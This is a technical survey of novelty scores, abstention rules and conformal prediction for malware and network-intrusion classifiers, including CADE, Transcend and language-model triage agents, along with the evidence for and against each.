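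One-class models can be trained on normal data alone. *MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic version, support vector data description, which draws a sphere around most of the training data. An input represented by the vector z is outside a sphere with centre c and radius R if ‖z − c‖² − R² is positive.

Reconstruction models use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. The score is the error in the rebuilt version x̂:

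novelty = ‖x − x̂‖²

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that measuring unfamiliarity by how poorly a model rebuilds an input assumes that familiar inputs vary in only a few ways, so a short summary is enough to rebuild them. An unfamiliar input should then be rebuilt poorly. But a rare legitimate backup may also be rebuilt poorly, and an attack made up of ordinary-looking connections may be rebuilt accurately.

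Zaro compared four supervised detectors with an autoencoder and an isolation forest, which scores an input by how easily random splits separate it from the rest. The autoencoder and isolation forest learned only from benign flows, and their thresholds allowed about 1% false alarms. The supervised detectors caught at least 90.9% of moderately altered known attacks but on average only 22.8% to 76.2% of flows from withheld attack families, depending on the model. Neither the benign-only models nor a classifier that rejected inputs with a low maximum softmax probability closed the gap between known and withheld attacks.

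Small changes to a score can also matter. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared several scores on embeddings of network attacks. A score that combined the likelihoods under all known classes beat one based on unweighted Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, but a weighted version of the Gaussian score beat both.

### CADE's distance to class centres

Security data often has thousands of features, and plain distances become less informative as the number of features grows. CADE, the system that Yang and colleagues built, therefore learns its own distance. It trains an autoencoder on pairs of examples, with a loss that has two parts:

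loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × [(1 − y) × d² + y × max(0, m − d)²]

The first part is the reconstruction error. In the second, d is the distance between the two embeddings, and y is 0 if the examples belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. Training therefore pulls members of a class together and pushes different classes at least m apart, which is called contrastive learning. Yang and colleagues set m to 10 and the weight λ to 0.1.

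Once the autoencoder is ready, CADE scores an input as follows:

1. It averages the embeddings of each class to find the class centre.
2. It measures the distance from each training example to its own class centre and takes the median, d̃.
3. It takes the median of the differences |d − d̃| and multiplies it by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. This is the class's median absolute deviation, or MAD.
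4. For a new input, it computes |d − d̃| / MAD for every class and keeps the smallest value. A value above 3.5 means that the input is an outlier for all known classes.

Suppose the closest class has a median distance of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.5, and the new input is 5.0 from the centre. The score is (5.0 − 2.0) / 0.5 = 6, well above the cut-off. (If the 0.5 still had to be multiplied by 1.4826, the score would be about 4.0, still above the cut-off.) For a more spread-out class with the same median but a MAD of 1.5, the same distance gives a score of 2, so the input is not flagged. Each class has its own tolerance, and a few odd training files hardly change the medians.

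Because the score uses an absolute value, CADE can also flag a file for being unusually close to the class centre. In the example, a file exactly at the centre would score (2.0 − 0) / 0.5 = 4, and CADE would flag it.

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on eight families of Android malware, withholding each family in turn, and did the same with three kinds of network attack. CADE's average F1 was 0.96 on both datasets. An autoencoder without the contrastive part scored 0.72 on the malware and 0.74 on the network attacks, while an earlier system, Transcend, scored 0.80 and 0.65. With the cut-off of 3.5, the plain autoencoder found no new samples, so the researchers had to remove its cut-off and use only its ranking. This suggests that a cut-off of 3.5 has little meaning outside the space that CADE learns.

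These F1 values are measured at the best stopping point on a ranked list, which the researchers could find because they knew the correct answers. An analyst working down the same list without those answers wouldn't know where to stop.

A test on 20,613 Windows malware files from a security company was harder. CADE's F1 was 0.97 with five known families in training and 0.87 with 15. With 15, it still caught files from 140 of the 155 new families. Most of the false flags came from new variants of known families, some of which lay further from older files in their own family than the new families did. An analyst may well want to see those variants, but they count as errors if the goal is to find new families.

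### The contrastive pseudo-loss

CADE's Android test contained only malware. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) tested CADE's approach, a contrastive autoencoder, on data that was about 90% benign apps, which is closer to what a scanner receives. When a new malware family, admogo, appeared, the autoencoder placed about half of its samples in or near the benign region. CADE's training treats two malware families as no more alike than a malware family and a benign app, so the autoencoder does not learn to place a new family near other malware.

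Chen and colleagues changed the training to account for degrees of similarity. The new training places members of the same malware family as close together as possible. It keeps different malware families within a distance m of each other, keeps benign apps within m of each other, and separates malicious from benign apps by at least 2m. A classifier then labels each embedding as malicious or benign. In their plot, the admogo samples now landed among the other malware, although the training data contained no admogo samples.

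Their novelty score, the pseudo-loss, reuses the training penalty. During training, the penalty shows how badly an example with a known label fits among the others. For a new app the label is unknown, so the method uses the classifier's own predicted label. It finds the nearest training examples and computes:

pseudo-loss = average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the predicted label
+ average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the other label
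+ λ × (−ln p)

Here d is the distance to a neighbour, p is the classifier's confidence in its label, and λ is a weight. The first line grows when apps with the same label are too far away, and the second grows when apps with the opposite label are too close.

With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, an app that the classifier labels malicious with 60% confidence could score 0.96. Its two malicious neighbours, at distances 0.6 and 0.7, contribute an average of 0.15. Its two benign neighbours, at 0.6 and 0.8, contribute an average of 0.30. The confidence part adds −ln 0.6 = 0.51. An app labelled malicious with 99% confidence, whose neighbours are all malicious and closer than 0.5, scores 0.01.

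Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real samples. An app from umpay, a new family, lay between the benign and malicious clusters and got a high pseudo-loss. Two altered samples from the known family fakeinst stayed close to other malware and got low pseudo-losses, so analysts didn't need to spend time on them.

In their main test, Chen and colleagues used the pseudo-loss to choose 200 apps a month for labelling, then retrained the classifier with the new labels. On apps from 2013 to 2018, the retrained classifier missed 9.4% of malware, compared with 14.1% for the best older method and 21.7% when CADE's score was used to choose the apps. On a newer dataset it missed 27.7%, compared with 40.3% for the best older method. These figures measure how useful the labels were for retraining, and they also reflect Chen and colleagues' use of a different classifier. They don't measure what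 share of new malware families the score would flag on the day they arrive.

### MAD-OOD and its 0.911

In December 2025, Ige and colleagues introduced MAD-OOD, a system for classifiers that read malware files as images. It treats each known family as a sphere in the embedding space and computes a z-score for the input against each family. The z-score is the input's distance from the sphere's centre minus the average distance, divided by the standard deviation. An input counts as familiar if at least one z-score lies between −1 and +1. A second network then combines this result with the image and the first classifier's prediction.

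Ige and colleagues report tests with 25 known families and an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of up to 0.911 on unseen families. AUC measures how well the system ranks files, not how many known files it flags at its actual cut-off. The range from −1 to +1 is narrow, since about 32% of a bell-shaped distribution lies outside it, but a file outside its own family's range may still fall within another's.

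The 0.911, on a dataset called MaleVis, is also the best of five results, and the other four range from 0.837 to 0.906. In a table of scores for individual known families, 12 of the 22 are below 0.5, and one is at 0.006. Two of the rival methods score below 0.25, so much worse than guessing that their scores may be reversed.

The paper has other inconsistencies. The abstract says the method needs no unfamiliar samples for training, but the training data, as described, includes some. One table lists 0.940 as the false positive rate, while another lists it as the true positive rate. The second is much more likely, but readers can't work out the false alarm rate from either table. Using a separate sphere for each family is reasonable and close to CADE's approach, but the headline number needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

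### Near and far novelty

Researchers distinguish far novelty, where an input looks nothing like the training data, from near novelty, where it belongs to a new class but resembles a known one. For a scanner of Windows programs, a PDF is an example of far novelty, and a new banking trojan that shares most of its code with an old one is an example of near novelty. Most distance scores can catch the PDF if feature extraction preserves the difference. The trojan is harder to flag as new, but failing to flag it may matter less if the scanner still labels it malicious.

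The worst case is a new attack that closely resembles normal activity. A novelty score depends only on the input's features, so if stolen data leaves in flows with the same sizes and timing as a nightly backup, any cut-off that flags the theft will also flag the backup, whatever formula is used. Li and colleagues showed this limit by training a simple classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though no real detector would have the unfamiliar ones. It still couldn't fully separate the harder sets, because the networks' embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped.

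Attackers can create the overlap on purpose. Zaro counts 42 of the 82 flow features as under an attacker's control. An attacker stealing data may also run the server that receives it, and could then shape the replies too. The more closely the theft resembles the backup, the lower its distance-based novelty score.

A feature that the imitation doesn't cover, such as the destination address, can help. The backup goes to the same storage server every night, while the stolen data goes to an address that the database server has never contacted. Zaro's features leave out addresses, but a separate check could flag new destinations. It would also flag backups whenever a company changes its backup provider.

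### What the scores need

The scores require very different things from the operator. In this table, "class labels" means the labels already needed to train the classifier.

| Score | Labels | Computing and storage | Added delay per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | None | Counters in the parser | Very small |
| Maximum softmax probability | Class labels | Nothing new | Almost none |
| Energy | Class labels | One sum over the logits | Almost none |
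| Mahalanobis distance | Class labels | An average per class and one matrix | Small |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | None of its own | Stored training embeddings | A search that grows with the training set |
| Ensemble disagreement | Class labels | Several trained models | One run per model, though they can run in parallel |
| One-class or reconstruction model | Examples of normal data | A second model | One extra run |
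| CADE | Family labels | A second network, plus a centre and spread per class | One extra run and one distance per class |
| Pseudo-loss | Benign or malicious, plus family | A specially trained classifier and stored embeddings | A neighbour search |

The delay matters most for tools that have to act at once, such as a scanner that holds up a download. For those tools, an operator could compute a quick score on every input and run a neighbour search only on the doubtful ones. The neighbour search is the better measure, but it would then miss any unfamiliar input that the quick score didn't mark as doubtful. CADE avoids the search by comparing inputs with class centres, whereas Transcend compares them with individual training examples. On the network data, Yang and colleagues measured an average run time of 1,423 seconds for CADE's detection experiments and 4,289 seconds for Transcend's.

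Stored examples are also a burden for tools that run on customers' machines, where managing large training sets raises storage and security concerns, according to *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024). The paper also criticises CADE for using an autoencoder that is independent of the classifier, because the autoencoder may react to patterns the classifier ignores and miss patterns the classifier depends on.

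### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Li and colleagues object to all of these methods. They argue that scores based on embeddings measure whether an input's features are far from those in training, and scores based on logits measure whether the model is unsure which known label to give, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. A familiar photograph that could show either of two known classes gets an uncertain score, while a classifier trained only on cats and dogs can confidently label an airplane "cat". They argue that no small change to the formula will fix this.

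A classifier can also be right about an unfamiliar program and wrong about a familiar one. Herzog and colleagues found that misclassified files often lie near CADE's class centres, where its novelty score is low. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, which used the same type of classifier and 200 labels a month, choosing apps to label by low confidence left 14.1% of malware undetected, while choosing them by CADE's score left 21.7%. A novelty score can be worse at finding the classifier's mistakes than the confidence score it was meant to improve on.

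Li and colleagues' evidence comes from images, and CADE's results show that a distance learned from family labels can detect new malware families quite well in some settings. But the objection is right that this distance is not the probability of an error, and a tool should not present it as one. The tool should report confidence and novelty separately.

An alert might read "DoS, 97%; novelty 6, cut-off 3.5". DoS is the best match among the known families, but the match is poor, so the analyst has reason to check where the traffic is going before following the DoS procedure. A second alert might read "DoS 52%, exploit 46%; novelty 1.2". That traffic resembles the training data, and the analyst has to decide which of two known procedures applies. If the tool merged each alert's numbers into one score and showed 50% for both, the analyst couldn't tell whether the traffic was unfamiliar or fell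 between two known families.

Reporting a novelty score alongside the classifier's confidence doesn't make either number more accurate. A data theft that looks like the nightly backup may still come out as "benign, 99%; novelty 0.8". Someone would then have a reason to check it only if they had information outside the classifier's features, such as the new destination address.

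## Turning scores into a decision to abstain

When a tool reports "DoS, 97%; novelty 6", it can act on its label, or it can abstain and pass the case to a person or a slower check. The right threshold for abstaining depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Choosing the cheapest action

Suppose a scanner can do three things with a file. Allowing an attack costs 100 units in damage. Blocking a harmless file costs 10 in disruption. Escalating a file costs 2 in analyst time, whatever the file turns out to be. If p is the probability that the file is an attack, the expected costs are:

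- allow: 100 × p
- block: 10 × (1 − p)
- escalate: 2

Allowing has a lower expected loss than escalating when 100p is less than 2, which means p is below 2%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than escalating when 10(1 − p) is less than 2, which means p is above 80%. Between 2% and 80%, the scanner should escalate.

| Attack probability | Allow | Block | Escalate | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
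| 0.5% | 0.50 | 9.95 | 2 | Allow |
| 30% | 30 | 7 | 2 | Escalate |
| 95% | 95 | 0.50 | 2 | Block |

This is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed for machines that read printed characters. In its simplest form, every error has a penalty of 1 and every abstention has a penalty of d. The expected penalty for giving the most probable label is 1 minus that label's probability, so the tool should abstain when the probability is below 1 − d. If having an analyst review a case is a tenth as bad as an error, d is 0.1 and the tool should abstain below 90%.

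The range of attack probabilities over which escalation is the best choice depends on its cost. Without an analyst, the scanner in the example would switch from allowing to blocking at an attack probability of about 9.1%, where both actions have an expected cost of about 9.1. If an escalation cost more than that, it would never be the best choice. Analysts also make mistakes. If they miss one attack in ten, an escalation costs 2 + 10p, and blocking becomes the best choice from 40% instead of 80%. The cost of 2 also assumes that an analyst is available, which fails when the queue is full.

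### A new attack scored at 0.1%

The cost rule depends on an accurate p, the estimated probability of an attack. Suppose a missed attack costs 100 and the scanner gives a new attack a p of 0.1%. The expected cost of allowing it is 0.1, so the scanner allows it, and the damage is 100. Changing the costs wouldn't help much. The scanner would escalate at 0.1% only if a missed attack cost 2,000, and it would then also escalate every ordinary file that scores between 0.1% and the blocking threshold.

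If the scanner is calibrated, about one in a thousand familiar files with a score of 0.1% is an attack. Nobody has measured that rate for files unlike any in the training or calibration data, so the novelty check has to come before the cost rule. If the novelty score is above its cut-off, the scanner ignores p and escalates the file.

Operators can use the same costs to decide whether this gate is worth having. Escalating 1,000 unfamiliar files costs 2,000, which is worthwhile if at least 20 of them are attacks that the scanner would otherwise have allowed. If only one is, escalation costs 2,000 to prevent a loss of 100. Sending those files to an automated check first would be better if the check catches the attack and costs less than 0.1 per file. Most new things on a network are harmless, so this second case may well be the usual one. Operators have to estimate the share of attacks from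 past escalations.

Another way to combine the two is to train the classifier with an "unknown" label. A single model then produces all the scores, and the operator can assign a penalty to "unknown" as to any other label. But the model can only learn this label from the unknown examples that developers have. VX-One, the network and malware classifier described earlier, labeled most of the changed Wacatac files "unknown" but got worse at naming malware families overall. The probabilities also still add up to 100%, so if an attack closely resembles harmless traffic, the model can give "benign" nearly all the probability and "unknown" almost none.

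An operator can also set two thresholds and let the tool act only when confidence is above one and novelty is below the other. Choosing both together on labelled cases may keep more cases automated than fixing the novelty cut-off first. But labelled cases contain few new attacks, so a strict novelty cut-off appears to waste analysts' time, and joint tuning will tend to loosen it. A gate is the safer default for security tools because the operator sets its novelty cut-off separately, for instance so that it flags 1% of familiar inputs. In every design, the thresholds have to come from the operator's own data, since VX-One's threshold of 0.99 worked on one dataset and failed on another.

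### Coverage and selective risk

Plain accuracy doesn't describe a tool that can abstain, because the tool can avoid its hardest cases. Two numbers replace it:

coverage = inputs that get a label / all inputs

selective risk = wrong labels / inputs that get a label

If a classifier receives 1,000 alerts, labels 800 and gets 16 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower selective risk.

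Like expected calibration error, selective risk is an average, so it can be low even when a tool misses rare attacks. If a tool labels all of a million flows "benign" and 100 of them are attacks, its selective risk is 0.01%. Operators should also compute the error rate among the attacks alone, which is 100% in this example.

### Why recalibration can't fix the order

A tool that abstains on its least confident cases first only benefits if those cases are more likely to be wrong. Take five alerts:

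| Alert | Confidence | Label | Confidence after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | Wrong | 90% |
| B | 95% | Right | 84% |
| C | 90% | Right | 80% |
| D | 80% | Right | 75% |
| E | 70% | Right | 71% |

The tool abstains on E first, which raises its selective risk from 20% to 25%. If it also abstains on D, the risk rises to 33%. With a perfect ranking, it would abstain on A alone and make no errors at 80% coverage.

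The tool is also overconfident, with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 80%. Recalibration lowers the average confidence to exactly 80%, but A still ranks highest and E is still the first alert dropped as the threshold rises. Any monotone recalibration, meaning one that never reverses the order of two scores, has the same limit. It can change the threshold needed to split the alerts a given way, but not which splits are possible.

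Rabanser analyses this by comparing real classifiers with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but abstains on all its wrong answers first. An ideal classifier with 80% accuracy makes no errors until its coverage exceeds 80%. Rabanser splits the gap between real and ideal into five sources of error, including cases where the features don't determine the answer (Bayes error), a model that can't represent the right answer (approximation error), and ranking error, as with alert A. A vendor's claim that its scores are well calibrated is therefore weak evidence that abstention will work.

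Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, because thresholds of 2% and 80% only make sense if the probabilities are accurate. The ranking determines which alerts the tool abstains on first, but how many it abstains on depends on calibration.

Improving the ranking requires new information about each case. Rabanser gets some of this information from copies of the model saved during training. If the copies disagree about an input, the tool abstains on it. This works with an existing architecture and training method, and it doesn't require training a full ensemble. A novelty score is another source, and could have moved A down the list if A was unlike the training data.

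### Conformal prediction with 99 alerts

Conformal prediction uses past labelled cases to find a cut-off with a known error rate, so unlike Chow's rule, it doesn't need accurate probabilities. For example, an operator who accepts a 10% error rate could find the cut-off from 99 labelled alerts not used in training.

1. For each of the 99 alerts, the operator computes a nonconformity score, which is higher when a label fits worse. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the correct label got 85%, the score is 0.15.
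2. The operator sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (1 − 0.10) × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For each new alert, the tool computes a score for every possible label and keeps the labels that score 0.70 or less. These are the labels with a probability of at least 30%.
4. If exactly one label remains, the tool acts on it. Otherwise it abstains.

Suppose a tool keeps only the labels that score above a cutoff. An alert scored "DoS 80%, exploit 15%" keeps only DoS, so the tool acts. An alert scored "DoS 52%, exploit 46%" keeps both labels and goes to an analyst, who at least knows which two to consider. If four labels score about 25% each, none remains and the alert also goes to an analyst.

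The new alert's correct label also has a nonconformity score, which is still unknown. If the new alert comes from the same source as the other 99, that score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the tool keeps the correct label. The tool can act on a wrong label only if it has dropped the correct one, so it acts on a wrong label for at most 10% of alerts.

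The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new alert in among the old ones wouldn't change their joint distribution. The classifier doesn't have to be good, but a poor one gets a higher cut-off, so it keeps more labels per alert and usually abstains more often.

The 10% error rate is an average over all alerts, so the errors could all fall on one family. An operator can calibrate each family separately, but a 10% target requires at least nine labelled examples per family. Nearly half of the malware families in EMBER2024 have five files or fewer. A 1% target requires at least 99 examples. With exactly 99, the cut-off is the largest of their scores, so a single mislabelled alert can determine it.

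The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all alerts, not as a share of the alerts the tool acts on. A tool that acts on 20% of alerts and gets half of those wrong still meets a 10% target.

### A target that an idle tool can meet

The extreme case is a tool that never acts, which meets any such target because it never makes an automatic mistake. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, a preprint by a different Li from the one who led the image study described earlier, builds a theory around this problem. It starts from a simple product:

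wrong actions among all alerts = share of alerts acted on × error rate when acting

If the first factor is zero, the product is zero no matter how bad the classifier is. Li first noticed this problem when one trained classifier met its target by abstaining on every alert. Li withdrew that result as evidence about that type of classifier because it did not recur in twenty retrainings, but the arithmetic holds without it.

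A tool can also lower its measured error by reporting less specific labels. MITRE ATT&CK is a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, which it groups under tactics, the attacker's immediate aims. If a tool names the wrong technique under the right tactic, a report that checks only tactics counts the answer as correct. Li uses the term "decision contract" for the combination of when a tool acts and what counts as a correct answer, and proves that the contract can only move the classifier's errors around:

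classifier errors = wrong actions + errors on abstained cases + errors hidden by broad labels

Suppose a classifier would get 100 of 1,000 alerts wrong. If it abstains on 70 of those and broad labels hide another 10 errors, the vendor can report a 2% error rate without changing the classifier. In Li's one test of real detailed labels, the hidden errors were negligible, at about one alert in 47,000.

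Li's remedy is to require a minimum share of automatic decisions as well as a maximum share of wrong ones. If a tool automatically labels at least 80% of alerts and mislabels at most 5% of all alerts, then at least 75% of alerts get a correct automatic label. At most 5/80, or 6.25%, of the automatic labels are wrong.

#### Six language models and four techniques

Li tested conformal prediction on three public collections of network attacks. Li gave a text description of each flow to six open language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which assigned a probability to each attack category. The models had no extra training for the task. The categories corresponded to four ATT&CK techniques: denial of service, password guessing, exploits against public servers and network scanning. Li calibrated on 200 attacks at a time, with error targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and repeated everything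 with five random splits of the data.

This gives 72 combinations of model, dataset and target. Li counted a combination as a success only if wrong automatic labels stayed within the target in all five splits, and 65 of the 72 (90.3%) passed. Some failures are expected, since the theoretical guarantee holds only on average over splits. With a 5% target, the tools automatically and correctly labelled an average of 83.4% of attacks across models and datasets.

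Results varied widely around that average. Two models correctly labelled 98.5% of the attacks in one dataset, while Gemma-2 correctly labelled only 6.3% in another. Gemma-2 still met the 5% target there, because only 3.6% of all alerts were automatically mislabelled. But it labelled so few alerts automatically that those errors made up 36.3% of its automatic labels.

The abstention rule also helped less than the headline figures suggest. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the model's top label already met the 5% target without any abstention. Adding the rule lowered the share of correct automatic labels in those 12 from 97% to 94%. The rule was more useful in the other six, where the top label alone missed the target. Two tree-based classifiers, XGBoost and LightGBM, did about as well as the best language models when Li gave them the same abstention rule.

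Relaxing the target from 5% to 20% lowered the average share of correct automatic labels from 83.4% to 74.5%, because a looser target lowers the cut-off and can leave an alert with no label. In the example with 99 alerts, a 40% target would make the 60th smallest score the cut-off, perhaps 0.15. The tool would then keep only labels with a probability of at least 85%, and the alert with "DoS 80%" would lose its only label. Loosening the target may therefore add to the analysts' workload, even if the operator meant to reduce it.

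Li's design also assumes that every alert is a real attack. It removes the probability of normal traffic and rescales the rest to total 100%. Suppose a false alarm reaches the tool with scores of 98% normal, 1.8% DoS and 0.2% scanning. After rescaling, DoS gets 90% and scanning 10%, so with a cut-off of 70% the tool would confidently label harmless traffic as DoS. Li's tests contain no normal traffic, so they can't show how often this would happen. In a SOC where most alerts are false alarms, another step would have to remove them first.

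### What the guarantee means for the tenth family

The data theft from the tenth family violates both conditions for the 10% guarantee. The calibration alerts contained no data theft, so the new alert isn't exchangeable with them. "Data theft" also isn't on the list of labels, so the tool can't keep the correct label at any cut-off, and label coverage for this family is 0% instead of the guaranteed 90%.

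The tool may still abstain if the probabilities are spread over several labels or no label reaches 30%. But if the classifier returns "DoS, 97%", DoS has a nonconformity score of 0.03 and is the only label the tool keeps, so the tool acts on it. If the classifier returns "benign, 99%", the tool closes the case. A stricter target might not help. In the DoS case, every other label has a probability of 3% or less, so the tool would keep a second label only if the cut-off rose to at least 0.97.

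The overall error rate may not show the problem either, because if thefts are rare, the tool could miss every one and still meet its 10% target.

In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) tested CP-Reject, which uses conformal prediction to decide which labels to reject. They trained it on one year of Android apps and applied it to the next two. The labels it kept were about as unreliable as the ones it rejected. It did much better on PDF files that changed little over time, which is consistent with drift having broken exchangeability in the Android apps.

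Li's results across datasets look more encouraging, though every attack in these tests belonged to one of the four known techniques. In eight tests, Li calibrated on one dataset and applied the cut-off to another. Wrong automatic labels stayed below 5% every time, but in one test only 4.3% of attacks got a correct automatic label. Reweighting old calibration cases after drift can sometimes restore part of the guarantee, but it can't add new labels.

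### Conformal evaluation in malware scanners

In conformal evaluation, the classifier assigns a label as usual, and a separate calculation determines whether to accept it. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for malware classifiers that get worse as malware changes. It treats a poor fit with past cases as a sign that the classifier's assumptions no longer hold.

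For each new file, it computes a p-value:

p-value = past files of the predicted class that are at least as strange as the new file / all past files of that class

Suppose a classifier labels a file "malicious", and only 6 of 200 past malicious files have an equal or higher nonconformity score. The p-value is then 3%. If the cut-off for malicious files is 5%, the tool rejects the label and sends the file for further analysis. The cut-off for "benign" can differ.

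*Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, a doctoral thesis by Jordaney (2019), explains why p-values can work better than probabilities for deciding when to abstain. Unlike probabilities, p-values don't have to add up to 100%, so they can all be low when a file fits no known class. When Jordaney left a Windows malware family called Tracur out of the training data, its files had p-values close to zero for all known families, while some of their probabilities were above 50%. A file with a 60% probability of belonging to a family can have a p-value near zero if almost every past member of that family scored above 99%.

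Jordaney uses two measures together. Credibility is the p-value of the predicted class. "Confidence", which here doesn't mean the classifier's confidence score, is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes, and it shows how clearly the file differs from them. A file that has low credibility and differs clearly from the other classes fits no class well, as one would expect from a new family. If a file has high credibility but doesn't differ clearly from another class, it is probably familiar but could belong to either.

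#### From Transcend to Transcendent

The original Transcend trained a new classifier for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimate would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Its Android evaluation used one collection of apps for training and another for testing. By one statistical measure, the malware in the two collections differed 3.7 times as much as malware from different periods of a single collection, so the drift was probably easier to detect than it would be in practice.

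Barbero and colleagues built a faster version called Transcendent. One variant sets aside part of the training data for calibration and took 11.5 processor hours. Another took about 36 hours. It divides the data into ten parts, calibrates a separate classifier on each, and accepts a label if most of the ten accept it. Both variants search for the cut-offs that give the best F1 on the accepted labels while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration files. Unlike conformal prediction, this search doesn't guarantee an error rate, and it assumes that the cut-offs will still work when the files change.

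The main test used 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Barbero and colleagues trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps and tested on each of the 48 later months. The table shows F1 for malware detection, averaged over those months.

| | One calibration set | Ten voting classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, no rejection | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Labels accepted by credibility | 0.76 | 0.95 |
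| Labels accepted by probability | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The runs with probabilities started from slightly lower baselines of 0.41 and 0.46, so probability thresholds helped a little in one case and hurt slightly in the other. With credibility and one calibration set, F1 stayed above 0.8 for two years. Also requiring a clear difference from the other class raised that variant's average from 0.76 to 0.89, but hardly changed the result with ten classifiers.

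The better results came with more work for analysts. Rejections began near the 15% limit, or about 20 apps a day, and averaged 26 a day over the whole test. Barbero and colleagues compare this with an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. But their dataset contains only about 140 apps a day. At the same rejection rate, a scanner that receives a million files a day could reject close to 200,000 of them.

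Operators can choose cut-offs that reject fewer inputs. When Barbero and colleagues chose cut-offs to minimize rejections while keeping F1 at 0.8 on the calibration data, rejections stayed below 10%, but the accepted labels got worse as the malware changed. When Transcendent accepted a label only if all ten classifiers agreed, it eventually rejected every app.

Barbero and colleagues also report that, with one calibration set, the classifier's F1 on the rejected apps was zero every month. They conclude that it would have mislabelled all of them, but a zero F1 means only that it caught none of the malware among them, because F1 ignores harmless apps correctly labelled benign. The dataset contains far fewer than 26 malicious apps a day, so many of the rejected apps must have been harmless, and the classifier may have labelled some of those correctly.

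#### What the p-value measures

A p-value is only as informative as the nonconformity score behind it. In a test on Windows malware, Barbero and colleagues based that score directly on the classifier's output probability, so credibility and probability rank the files within each predicted class in the same order. They reported that credibility again worked better than thresholds on probability, but since the ranking is the same, the improvement must come from where the cut-offs were set. A malicious file that the classifier confidently calls benign will still get high credibility.

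Whether the tool abstains on the data theft labelled "DoS, 97%" depends on how the real DoS floods in the calibration data scored. If nearly all of them scored above 99.5%, the p-value is tiny and the tool abstains. If a third of them scored 97% or less, the p-value is about 33% and the tool probably accepts the label. For a theft labelled "benign, 99%", the tool abstains only if harmless traffic usually scores above 99%.

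A nonconformity score based on distance from the training data could do better, because it can flag an unfamiliar file even when the classifier is confident. Barbero and colleagues suggest developing stronger scores with CADE, which measures each file's distance from the centre of its class. They also note that the published comparison, in which CADE beat Transcend, used an arbitrary nonconformity score and left out Transcend's cut-offs. It is therefore unclear how much of CADE's advantage came from its learned distance, and neither paper tests the two systems together.

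## Uncertainty in scanners and triage agents built on language models

Chow's rule and conformal prediction both start from a number that the classifier computes for each label. A language model instead produces text by repeatedly picking a likely next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An operator who wants a confidence score can ask the model for a percentage, read its token probabilities, run it several times and count how often it gives each answer, or compare its answer with a second model's. These methods measure different things, and any of them can produce a high score when the verdict is wrong.

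### A percentage in the answer

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for a number between 0 and 1 along with its verdict. The model generates a score such as 0.95 like any other text, as a likely continuation of what came before. Because the score is not calculated from how often the model was right in similar cases, it can depend heavily on the instructions and on how convincing the model's own explanation sounds.

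*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDA, a system that investigates alerts with several agents, which are language models that can take steps such as searching logs. In one trace, the alert was a false alarm about a successful login to a mail server. One agent saw seven logins from the same address in three minutes and reported an attack with a confidence of 0.95. Another objected that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. A third, running on the same model with the same evidence, closed the alert with a confidence of 0.90. An analyst who saw only the first verdict would have had no hint that it was wrong.

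Stated scores also bunch together. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports that when 19 language models rated the risk of prompts from 0 to 1, 15 of them gave exactly 0.0 to all 20 harmless prompts. Those ratings are right, but an operator can't use twenty identical scores to choose the most doubtful prompt for an analyst to review. The ratings also changed with the language of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini gave 41 of 49 harmful prompts a score of at least 0.5 in English, but only 31 of them in Spanish.

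### Token probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits to probabilities with softmax. If "benign" has a probability of 97% where the verdict goes, the operator can use 97% as the confidence score. This number comes directly from the model's calculations and has finer gradations than a percentage the model writes in its answer. But it measures how likely a word is to come next, which is only indirectly related to whether the verdict is right.

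A language model can split its probability between words that mean the same thing, so the top token's probability can understate the model's confidence in a verdict. If the model gives "benign" 45%, "harmless" 40% and "attack" 15% as the next token, the top token has only 45%, but the two words for a harmless verdict total 85%. Developers can avoid this by allowing only a fixed list of labels and rescaling their probabilities to total 100%. But the label set is then closed again, and a conformal wrapper like Li's can't add a missing label.

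The verdict's probability also depends on where the verdict appears in the output. If the model first writes three paragraphs arguing that an alert is harmless, it will almost certainly write "benign" next. The probability of that word then mostly measures whether the verdict agrees with the paragraphs, which may rest on a misreading of the logs. A tool that puts the verdict first avoids this, but loses any accuracy the model would have gained by working through the evidence beforehand.

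### Agreement among repeated runs

Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so an operator can run the same case several times and count how often each verdict appears. A verdict that appears in all ten runs looks safer to rely on than one that appears in six, but the count measures only how stable the verdict is.

Voting helps only if single runs are usually right. If each run misses 30% of attacks and the misses are independent, a majority vote of three runs misses 21.6%, but if each run misses 60%, the vote misses 64.8%. In practice the misses aren't independent, because the runs share a model, a prompt and often the same evidence.

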